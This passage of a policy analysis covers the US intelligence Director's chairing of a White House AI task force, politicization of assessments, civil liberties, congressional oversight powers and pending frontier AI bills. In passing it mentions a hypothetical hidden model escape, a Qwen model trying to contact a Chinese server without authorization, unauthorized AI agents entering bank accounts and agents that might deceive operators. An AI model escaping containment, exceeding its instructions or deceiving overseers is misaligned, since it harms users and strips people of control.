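An analyst can also yield to the Director without being ordered to. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments, but it concluded that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". On AI, an analyst who expects an argument with the Director might add a caveat, wait for one more source or choose an easier subject. None of these is improper by itself, so the pattern is very hard to detect.

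### How good are the replies?

The first reply is that career analysts, not the Director, write the assessments. Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it was never appropriate for a Director to substitute his own analysis for theirs, because they have the expertise, training and access. He answered "No" when asked whether he would ever encourage an analyst to adjust an assessment to avoid White House criticism. He promised to notify the intelligence committees if he or another senior leader did substitute his own judgment for the analysts', and to protect analysts from punishment for conclusions he disliked.

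These answers are good, and more specific than a nominee's have to be, but they are weaker in two places. When the committee asked for examples of times he had told an unpopular truth, he replied that he had done so throughout his career, without naming one. When Senator Michael Bennet asked how he would "specifically protect" intelligence leaders from political blowback for contrarian assessments, he said he would cultivate an environment in which leaders understood the need for integrity, which is presumably less firm than Collins would have wanted.

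Senator Mark Kelly, pointing to Clayton's evasive answers about the 2020 election, doubted that he would refuse if Trump asked him to slant intelligence (Cronkite News, 2026). That doubt is fair, but it would apply equally if Clayton had nothing to do with the task force.

Career analysts can protect the assessments only if ODNI has enough of them. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), Bennet called the council's staffing "depleted" and asked Clayton to restore it with a qualified chairperson and senior officers. Clayton promised only to review the council's composition and take "appropriate steps". His later effort to bring back former ODNI staff may be one of those steps.

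The second reply is the ombudsman, a post Clayton called a confidential resource that works closely with the inspector general. Under section 1020, the ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and start inquiries. But the ombudsman works for the Director, and nobody in this system can order the Director to withdraw an assessment. Section 1020 covers analysts inside ODNI, and Directive 203 requires other agencies to name someone for their own staff.

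The ombudsman has nonetheless been willing to report politicization. Barry Zulauf, who held the post during the 2020 election, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2021 that it had affected work on foreign interference. Analysts of Russia had complained that managers were slow to pass on conclusions policymakers would not welcome. Some analysts of China had been reluctant to call Beijing's actions interference because they disliked the policies their work might support.

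Both problems could arise over AI. Analysts who think the race with China is reckless might slant their work against Clayton's policy, and ambitious ones might slant it in his favor. Taking him off the task force would not stop opponents of the policy from slanting their work. Zulauf's report also reached Congress two months after the election, and a similar delay would be harmful with AI because companies replace their models every few months.

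The most practical defense of the arrangement is speed. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service has someone inside an American AI company. Clayton can see the secret report and already knows the company's chief executive from the task force. He could have the right people talking within two hours, once officials had agreed on what the company may know. An official who knows which decisions are pending can also ask the agencies better questions, which is why Kent feared distance between intelligence and policy. One person Gold quoted called Clayton "a problem-solver with good instincts".

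Speed is an advantage, but the Director could have most of it as an ordinary member of the task force, because he would attend the same meetings and know the same executives. Chairing the task force also makes him responsible for its recommendations, which gives him a stake in them.

Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, pointed out to PBS that Clayton is inexperienced in intelligence. That may make him more willing to defer to analysts, but it may also make it harder for him to notice when they are telling him what he wants to hear.

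### If analysts found that racing raises the danger

Clayton's remark to the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" gives the objection a concrete basis. Other members of the administration share his view. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, now a fellow member of the task force, said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

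Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which managers at a Chinese laboratory tell engineers to skip containment tests because an American rival is about to release a stronger model. A CIA source describes the same thing at a second laboratory. Analysts conclude that faster American releases would probably increase the chance of a Chinese accident. That conclusion is proper foreign intelligence, but it is close to the opposite of what the chair of the task force has been telling reporters.

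The Director's policy could affect the assessment at several points:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nobody asks whether the race affects safety in Chinese laboratories | Very little; the Director sets priorities |
| Drafting | "Likely" becomes "roughly even chance" without new evidence | Directive 203; the ombudsman |
| Combining the agencies' views | A dissent shrinks to a footnote | Directive 203; the agencies' own leaders can object |
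| Telling the President | The finding arrives after he has decided, or as a brief aside | The duty to provide timely intelligence; other advisers who have read the assessment |

The protections are strongest in the middle of the process, when analysts have a text to point to. They are weak at the start because an ombudsman cannot investigate an assessment that no one requested. Trump's order in NSPM-11 to prioritize foreign AI covers threats to American competitiveness, so even without bad faith, agencies have more encouragement to measure how fast China is advancing than to study how the race affects China's safety work.

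An honest assessment of this kind would not refute Clayton, because coming second and racing could both be very dangerous. The finding might support a slowdown or an agreement with Beijing, but it could also support helping Chinese engineers with their safety tests, or trying to get so far ahead that China gives up. Intelligence officers can estimate each danger, but choosing among these policies means weighing one danger against another, which is the President's job.

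Clayton could therefore report the finding faithfully and still recommend moving quickly. But Trump would hear both from the same person, probably in the same meeting, and might not be able to tell the agencies' judgment from Clayton's.

Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his public statements as Director "will always reflect current IC [intelligence community] intelligence assessments". He was answering a question about elections but did not limit his answer to them. So when he says that the risk of not being first is high, the public already cannot tell whether he is reporting the agencies' conclusion or giving the administration's opinion, and he is probably doing some of each.

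The answer matters to the debate over slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, but he opposes a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, so the United States should pause soon and try to negotiate with China. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland's plan depends on judging the Chinese leadership's intentions, which intelligence agencies are better equipped to do than bloggers or chief executives. If Clayton's public position biased that judgment, the government could miss an available deal or pursue one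 that China would not accept.

### Civil liberties

A second objection concerns what an intelligence chief might do with his access to Americans, and it would hold even if every assessment were perfect. Clayton's task force job covers economic policy and includes consulting consumers and religious groups, among others. Many of these people would talk freely to the Commerce Department but may be more careful with the man who oversees the CIA and the NSA.

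The dispute over data centers is the most likely source of trouble. The task force should hear from local opponents of new data centers, among others. In July the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, asked Clayton about reports that China, Russia and Iran were inflaming this debate. Clayton said he did not know of any intelligence on the matter, but he agreed when Cotton asked him to commit to directing the agencies "to monitor agents of foreign propaganda".

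Foreign governments may well be influencing opponents of data centers, and the agencies should look for this abroad. But a similar search has gone wrong before. In 1967 the CIA began a program called CHAOS to look for foreign backing of the movement against the Vietnam War. It found no significant foreign control, and by the program's end its computer index held the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations. A Director who runs a consultation on data centers while his agencies look for foreign influence over the data centers' opponents will have to be very careful to keep the two separate.

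Gabbard's trip to Georgia over 2020 election records, recounted by PBS, had already drawn the office into a domestic dispute. Free Press' *Trump Nominee Jay Clayton's Refusal to Respond Honestly to Senators Is Disqualifying* (2026) warned that making a Trump loyalist Director would devastate Americans' civil liberties. The advocacy group wrote this in sweeping terms before the task force existed, so it is better evidence of distrust than of any particular abuse.

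Clayton's defenders can reply that chairing a meeting gives the agencies no new power to collect information. The limits on their domestic activity still apply, and Clayton promised the committee to protect Americans' constitutional rights, "including their First Amendment rights". The groups can also decline to attend, but a church that wants to influence AI policy may prefer to speak to someone who sees the President every week.

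This reply works well against fears of wiretaps, but less well against fears about information people hand over voluntarily. If an agency received a list of activists with notes of what each had said, it might be able to keep the list as public information or as information given with consent. Clayton also agreed that *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on cell-phone location data, applies to the intelligence community, but he would not say whether it limits agencies' use of data they can buy about Americans until he had reviewed their practice.

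An intelligence chief who makes economic policy faces a different temptation, to use foreign companies' secrets to help American ones. The agencies learn these secrets, and the task force hears from American companies that would profit from them. A 2022 executive order on signals intelligence ruled out collecting trade secrets to give American businesses a competitive advantage. That rule is harder to follow when the official who receives the intelligence must also promote American AI.

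### Which safeguards would help

Appointing someone else to chair the task force would best address both objections. Vance or the President's science adviser could lead it, with Clayton attending to report what the agencies know. Trump could make that change quickly. Clayton would lose some influence over the companies, and the response to an emergency might be slightly slower.

If Clayton continues to chair the task force, the easiest way to protect the intelligence assessments is to separate them from policy advice in writing. The National Intelligence Council could send its judgments on AI directly to the President and every task force member with the necessary clearance, in its own words and with any dissents attached. Clayton could then argue for whatever policy he liked. When speaking publicly, he could also say whether he was giving the agencies' judgment or his own.

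Neither step would help with questions that nobody asks. To address those, the council needs some freedom to choose its own subjects, and a chairperson who can expect to keep the job after giving an unwelcome answer. The ombudsman could also review the main AI assessments each year without waiting for a complaint, and send the results to the Director and the intelligence committees at the same time.

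Answering the civil liberties objection requires rules about records. An official from outside the intelligence community, perhaps at the Commerce Department, could run the public consultations and hold the notes and attendance lists. A written rule could bar the agencies from copying or searching that material unless they had the legal grounds needed to investigate the person named in it. If Clayton's agencies found foreign money behind a campaign against a data center, they could take the evidence to the FBI, and he could leave the decision about the data center to someone else.

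## How Congress's powers compare with the Director's

Congress can pass laws that AI companies must obey, which the Director cannot do. Congress also created the Director's office, funds it and can question the Director under oath. But it has no intelligence agencies of its own, so its members depend largely on the agencies the Director leads for what they know about foreign AI.

| Power | Congress | Director |
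|---|---|---|
| Making binding rules for companies | Can pass a law, with the President's signature or two-thirds of both chambers | None, apart from security terms for classified contracts |
| Spending money | Decides what each program gets and can attach conditions | Proposes the intelligence budget and directs its release; can move only small sums |
| Compelling testimony and documents | Committees can subpoena companies and officials, but enforcing a subpoena against officials is slow | Has a right to other departments' national security information; cannot compel companies |
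| Confirming officials | The Senate accepts or rejects nominees, including the Director and the head of the NSA | Must agree to candidates for eight intelligence posts |
| Collecting secret intelligence | None | Directs what the agencies collect, but does not run their operations |
| Setting intelligence priorities | Can require reports, and fund or forbid programs | Sets them, subject to the President |
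| Informing the public | Holds hearings and publishes reports; needs a formal process to disclose secrets | Publishes the annual threat assessment; can declassify intelligence after consulting the agency that produced it |

A congressional committee cannot by itself regulate a company. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill in both chambers and presenting it to the President.

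Congressional committees have much more power than the Director to get information. A company has no executive privilege, so a committee with a valid legislative purpose can subpoena its records and executives. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes subpoenas for Nvidia's board as likely. Clayton could invite Huang to a task force meeting but could not make him attend.

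Congress has leverage over the Director because it controls funding. Under section 504 of the National Security Act, an agency can generally spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. Congress can also withhold part of a budget until it receives a document. In Public Law 119-60, it withheld a quarter of the Secretary of Defense's travel money, partly to obtain video of US strikes on boats.

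The Senate's power over appointments is strong, but a president can avoid it for a while. Senators got a long list of written promises from Clayton before they voted on him. They had no such leverage over Pulte, whom Trump made acting Director without a Senate vote.

A senator who learns classified information about a dangerous model can't simply tell voters. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in their chamber, but the chamber can still punish them. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose the information, but if the President objects, the full Senate decides. A Director who wants the public to know can usually release it faster.

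### What the intelligence committees have a right to know

Title V of the National Security Act sets out what the executive branch must tell the intelligence committees. Section 501 requires the President to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including important planned ones. Section 502 puts a similar duty on the Director and the heads of the agencies for everything except covert action. They must also report significant intelligence failures and provide information about intelligence activities when either committee asks for it. Agencies do not need the committees' approval, so they can go ahead with an operation that every member dislikes.

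Under section 502, officials must have "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and they can use that phrase to delay a briefing or leave out details. But under section 501, the Act doesn't let them withhold information from the committees merely because it is classified.

Covert action means secretly trying to influence events abroad, for example by sabotaging a foreign data center. The President must approve it in a written finding, and section 503 requires him to report the finding to the intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight leaders: the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each committee. He must explain in writing why he limited the notice. Within 180 days he must either tell the other committee members or explain why he still can't.

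The Senate Intelligence Committee asked Clayton whether the executive branch could ever limit notice of anything other than covert action. He acknowledged a "presumption" that it would generally notify the committees, but cited the President's inherent powers as Commander in Chief and wrote that he was "not in a position to say" that the executive branch "could ever limit such notification." He evidently meant to leave the possibility open, though he didn't literally claim the power, because he went on to promise full information "barring such extreme circumstances."

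After the attacks of September 11, the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about an NSA program that collected some Americans' international communications without warrants. The program was intelligence collection, not covert action. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the program because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. A senator briefed alone on a secret use of a frontier model would have much the same difficulty.

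Clayton was also vague about documents. The committee asked him about access for its staff and audit team, about raw intelligence reports, and about whether a finished assessment could be "privileged". Each time, he answered that he would accommodate its "legitimate oversight needs" while protecting the executive branch's "confidentiality interests". Those interests are a broader ground for refusal than the sensitive matters section 502 describes. He did not mention sources and methods in his answer about finished assessments. He was firmer elsewhere, agreeing that Congress should be notified of important assessments and agreeing to meet the deadlines in the annual intelligence acts.

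Title V covers what intelligence agencies do, so the model escape that the hypothetical company hid would not by itself require anyone to report to Congress. The intelligence committees might hear of it if an NSA analyst had come across the model's network traffic. If a foreign intelligence service stole the model because the FBI missed a warning, the Director might have to report a significant intelligence failure.

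### The inspector general and whistleblowers

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community investigates programs the Director is responsible for and must inform the Director and the intelligence committees of serious problems. The President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The Director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the committees the reasons within seven days.

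Unlike the Director, the inspector general can subpoena documents from private parties. That power is for reviewing intelligence programs, so it might cover an AI company's records about a model it sold to the CIA but probably not its records about commercial products. The House version of this year's intelligence bill would give the inspector general more powers, according to Federal News Network.

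An intelligence employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a lie to Congress, to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the Director receives it and has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern under the legal definition. The committees got the complaint only after the inspector general told them it existed and the House committee subpoenaed it. Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

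An ODNI analyst who saw a manager suppress a finding about AI could probably use this route. An engineer at the hypothetical AI company would have more trouble. The law might cover him as a contractor's employee, because his company sells to the CIA. But the escape involved a different model and no intelligence activity. He could still tell a member of Congress, but he would need another law to protect his job.

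### Why several committees share AI

Congress set up the intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations into abuses such as the CIA's CHAOS program. The committees are small, have secure rooms, and do much of their work in private. House Intelligence Committee (2026) quotes its chairman, Rick Crawford, as saying that the committee has a "heightened responsibility" because the agencies work out of public sight. These arrangements suit overseeing secret operations but not writing rules for an industry, which needs public hearings where companies, their competitors and their critics can all argue.

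| Committees | What they oversee | A typical AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Senate and House Intelligence | Intelligence agencies, including ODNI | How good are China's models? |
| Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce; House Science | Between them, the FTC, NIST and much technology policy | Must a company test a model before release? |
| Senate and House Armed Services | The Defense Department | When may a weapon select its own target? |
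| Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Export controls | Who may buy advanced chips? |
| The two homeland security committees | CISA | How can a hospital defend its network? |
| Senate and House Judiciary | The Justice Department, the FBI and surveillance law | When do agents need a warrant? |

The appropriations committees fund all of this. The committees' work overlaps. In the Nvidia case, the House Intelligence Committee scheduled a briefing for the second week of December, and the Senate Banking Committee is due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17.

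Splitting oversight among committees makes it harder for one company or agency to win over everyone who supervises it, but each committee may see only part of a problem. Clayton's task force complicates oversight further because its chair answers to the intelligence committees in his other job, while much of the task force's subject falls under the commerce committees.

### The Cantwell and Rounds letters

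Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have written to Clayton twice about the task force's work. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Rounds, a Republican, sits on the Intelligence Committee but signed the letters as chairman of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity and co-chair of the Senate's AI caucus.

In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. They wanted stronger standards from NIST, more government testing of models, and outside testers to supplement the government's work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also asked for adequate funding for the Commerce Department's AI center, which they called by a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

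The second letter, dated November 17, 2026, went to Clayton alone (full text in Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The senators warned that AI now helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster than many organizations can repair them. Their examples included old flaws that AI had found in PHP (software behind millions of websites) and unauthorized AI agents that had accessed bank customers' accounts.

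They urged the task force to bring AI developers, cybersecurity companies and federal agencies together to work on two priorities. The first is getting defensive AI tools to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. The second is securing the AI agents used for defense. An agent that can repair a program can also damage it or exceed its instructions. They also proposed a national "grand challenge" to shorten the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting people from it. Its plan would name the responsible agencies, the milestones, and the money and authority required.

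The senators addressed the letter to Clayton at ODNI, but nearly everything they requested is work for the task force, NIST or CISA. The exception is their fourth example, in which researchers at the AI company Cohere found that a Chinese Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. The senators conceded that this did not show malicious intent, and Cohere competes with Qwen's maker. Clayton's agencies could investigate whether the behavior was deliberate.

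The letter sets no deadline for a reply, and no law requires Clayton to answer. In early December, the task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The White House accord had set no such deadline. The task force's deadline fits the senators' October call for outside testing better than their November proposal for cyber defense.

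### A worked case: getting the unpublished framework

A congressional committee wants the framework for early government access to AI models, which officials finished in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had also asked the White House to publish it.

The committee would probably start with a letter. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators had already sent one asking about industry's influence on the framework. The administration can ignore letters from minority-party senators fairly safely, because only a committee or its chamber can issue a subpoena and the majority party controls that decision. Democrats gain that control in January.

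An old law gives the minority party a limited way to get information from executive agencies. It requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. But courts have not settled whether the members can enforce it.

The White House could refuse a subpoena on several grounds. Classification is a poor one, since the framework is not classified. Officials could withhold drafts and internal advice to protect frank discussion, but that argument is weaker for a finished document. They could also argue that the framework reflects communications with the President, which are protected by a stronger form of executive privilege that can cover final documents. Officials weakened that argument by showing a draft to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

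The answer also depends on which of Clayton's jobs the committee asks about:

| | Clayton as Director | Clayton as head of the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Best-placed committee | Senate or House Intelligence | Senate Commerce or House Oversight |
| Duty to provide the framework | Section 502, if it concerns an intelligence activity and he has it | None under Title V; the committee would need a subpoena |
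| Likely refusal | Testing American products is not an intelligence activity | It would reveal advice to the President |
| Weak point of the refusal | The NSA helped write the framework and decides which models are covered | Officials finished it two months before Trump created the task force |

In 2002, Tom Ridge, who ran homeland security policy from the White House, refused to testify formally to Senate appropriators. The Bush administration argued that he was a presidential adviser whom the Senate had not confirmed. Clayton could not easily refuse on the same grounds, because the Senate has confirmed him and the law keeps his office outside the Executive Office of the President. He could, however, appear as Director and decline to answer questions about the task force.

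If Clayton defied a subpoena, the full House or Senate could hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute and would almost certainly decline. A lawsuit could take years, and by then an AI framework would be out of date. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

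The committee might do better to subpoena a company that has a copy of the framework. The White House could ask a court to stop the company from complying, as the Justice Department did in 1976 when a House subcommittee sought AT&T's records of national security wiretaps. The appeals court at first declined to rule for either side and told them to negotiate, and they eventually reached an agreement. The most likely outcome here is a similar agreement that lets members and a few staff read the framework in a closed room. This would allow them, but not the public, to judge whether it is any good.

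Congress could also withhold money from an office until it supplies the framework, or pass a law requiring publication. Either would need Trump's signature, which he might give if the provision were part of a defense bill he wanted.

### The frontier AI bills

Congress has not passed a law setting general safety rules for frontier models. Three serious proposals under consideration would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, not in ODNI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

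| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would evaluate models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
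| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

SAFE goes furthest on loss of control. It would require testing models before internal use as well as before release, so a company might have to show a model to the government before using it for its own research. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when a model harmed others through actions nobody intended.

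SAFE is the only bill with a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the first version of FRONTIER, has not joined the revised bill. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up FRONTIER in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

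Republican leaders have worked on a different bill. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, considered guardrails for frontier models sensible, while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later, Thune said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

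Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations. She published a framework in October under which NIST would set standards, government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and developers would have to report safety incidents, which could include the hypothetical company's escape. The framework has no legislative text, and her staff had not settled how to enforce it, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Earlier in the year, she had co-sponsored Republican Senator Todd Young's milder bill, which would put the Commerce Department's AI center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

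All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Sponsors can reintroduce them, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, but a Democratic Congress will still face Trump's veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees that as a chance for lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

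The groups that want strict rules fear that sort of compromise. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, and opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

### The intelligence and defense bills

The annual intelligence and defense bills have a better chance, because Congress usually passes them even when it passes little else. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 in May, 14 to 3. Senator Warner's office described the bill as increasing both support for the agencies' use of AI and oversight of it (*Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly won provisions on transparency and accountability in the agencies' use of AI,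 including in decisions that could kill people, according to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

The House committee approved its own version in a closed session on July 20, which includes the chief AI officer and the extra money for frontier models. Both bills mainly cover how intelligence agencies buy, use and supervise AI, and are not a substitute for rules on what companies release to the public.

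By mid-October, the defense bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A combined defense bill dated December 8 includes the intelligence act as one of its nine divisions (U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally means that negotiators from the two chambers have agreed on the wording. Negotiators can drop provisions that were in the committees' versions. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, and Trump had to sign it.

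### Does Congress have the expertise and the speed?

The doubts about Congress's technical expertise are reasonable. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical subjects. ARI and its co-signers told senators that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. Even a well-informed member can overstate a technical finding, as Warner may have done when he described the NSA's tests of Mythos.

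Members of Congress need to decide which risks are unacceptable, give an agency the power and money to act, and notice when it fails. They don't have to evaluate models themselves, just as they don't inspect aircraft. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon may need national security experts, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators. Congress can write that division of labor into law without knowing how to run either test. It also has the Government Accountability Office, whose staff include scientists and engineers. Congress probably has enough expertise to make law, as long as the executive branch lets staff with security clearances see the evidence.

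Congress's harder problem is acting quickly. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. Trump's officials, by contrast, designed a voluntary testing framework in about two months.

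Congress can move quickly when both parties agree. In March 2024 the House passed a bill to force the sale of TikTok eight days after members introduced it, and it became law the following month. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it, so even a law passed quickly depends on a president willing to enforce it. Moving slowly can also be useful, since a hasty AI law could lock in the wrong test.

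The SAFE draft tries to deal with the problem by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed a law with that delay in June 2025, most of it would be taking effect now, after AI companies had replaced the leading models its drafters knew.
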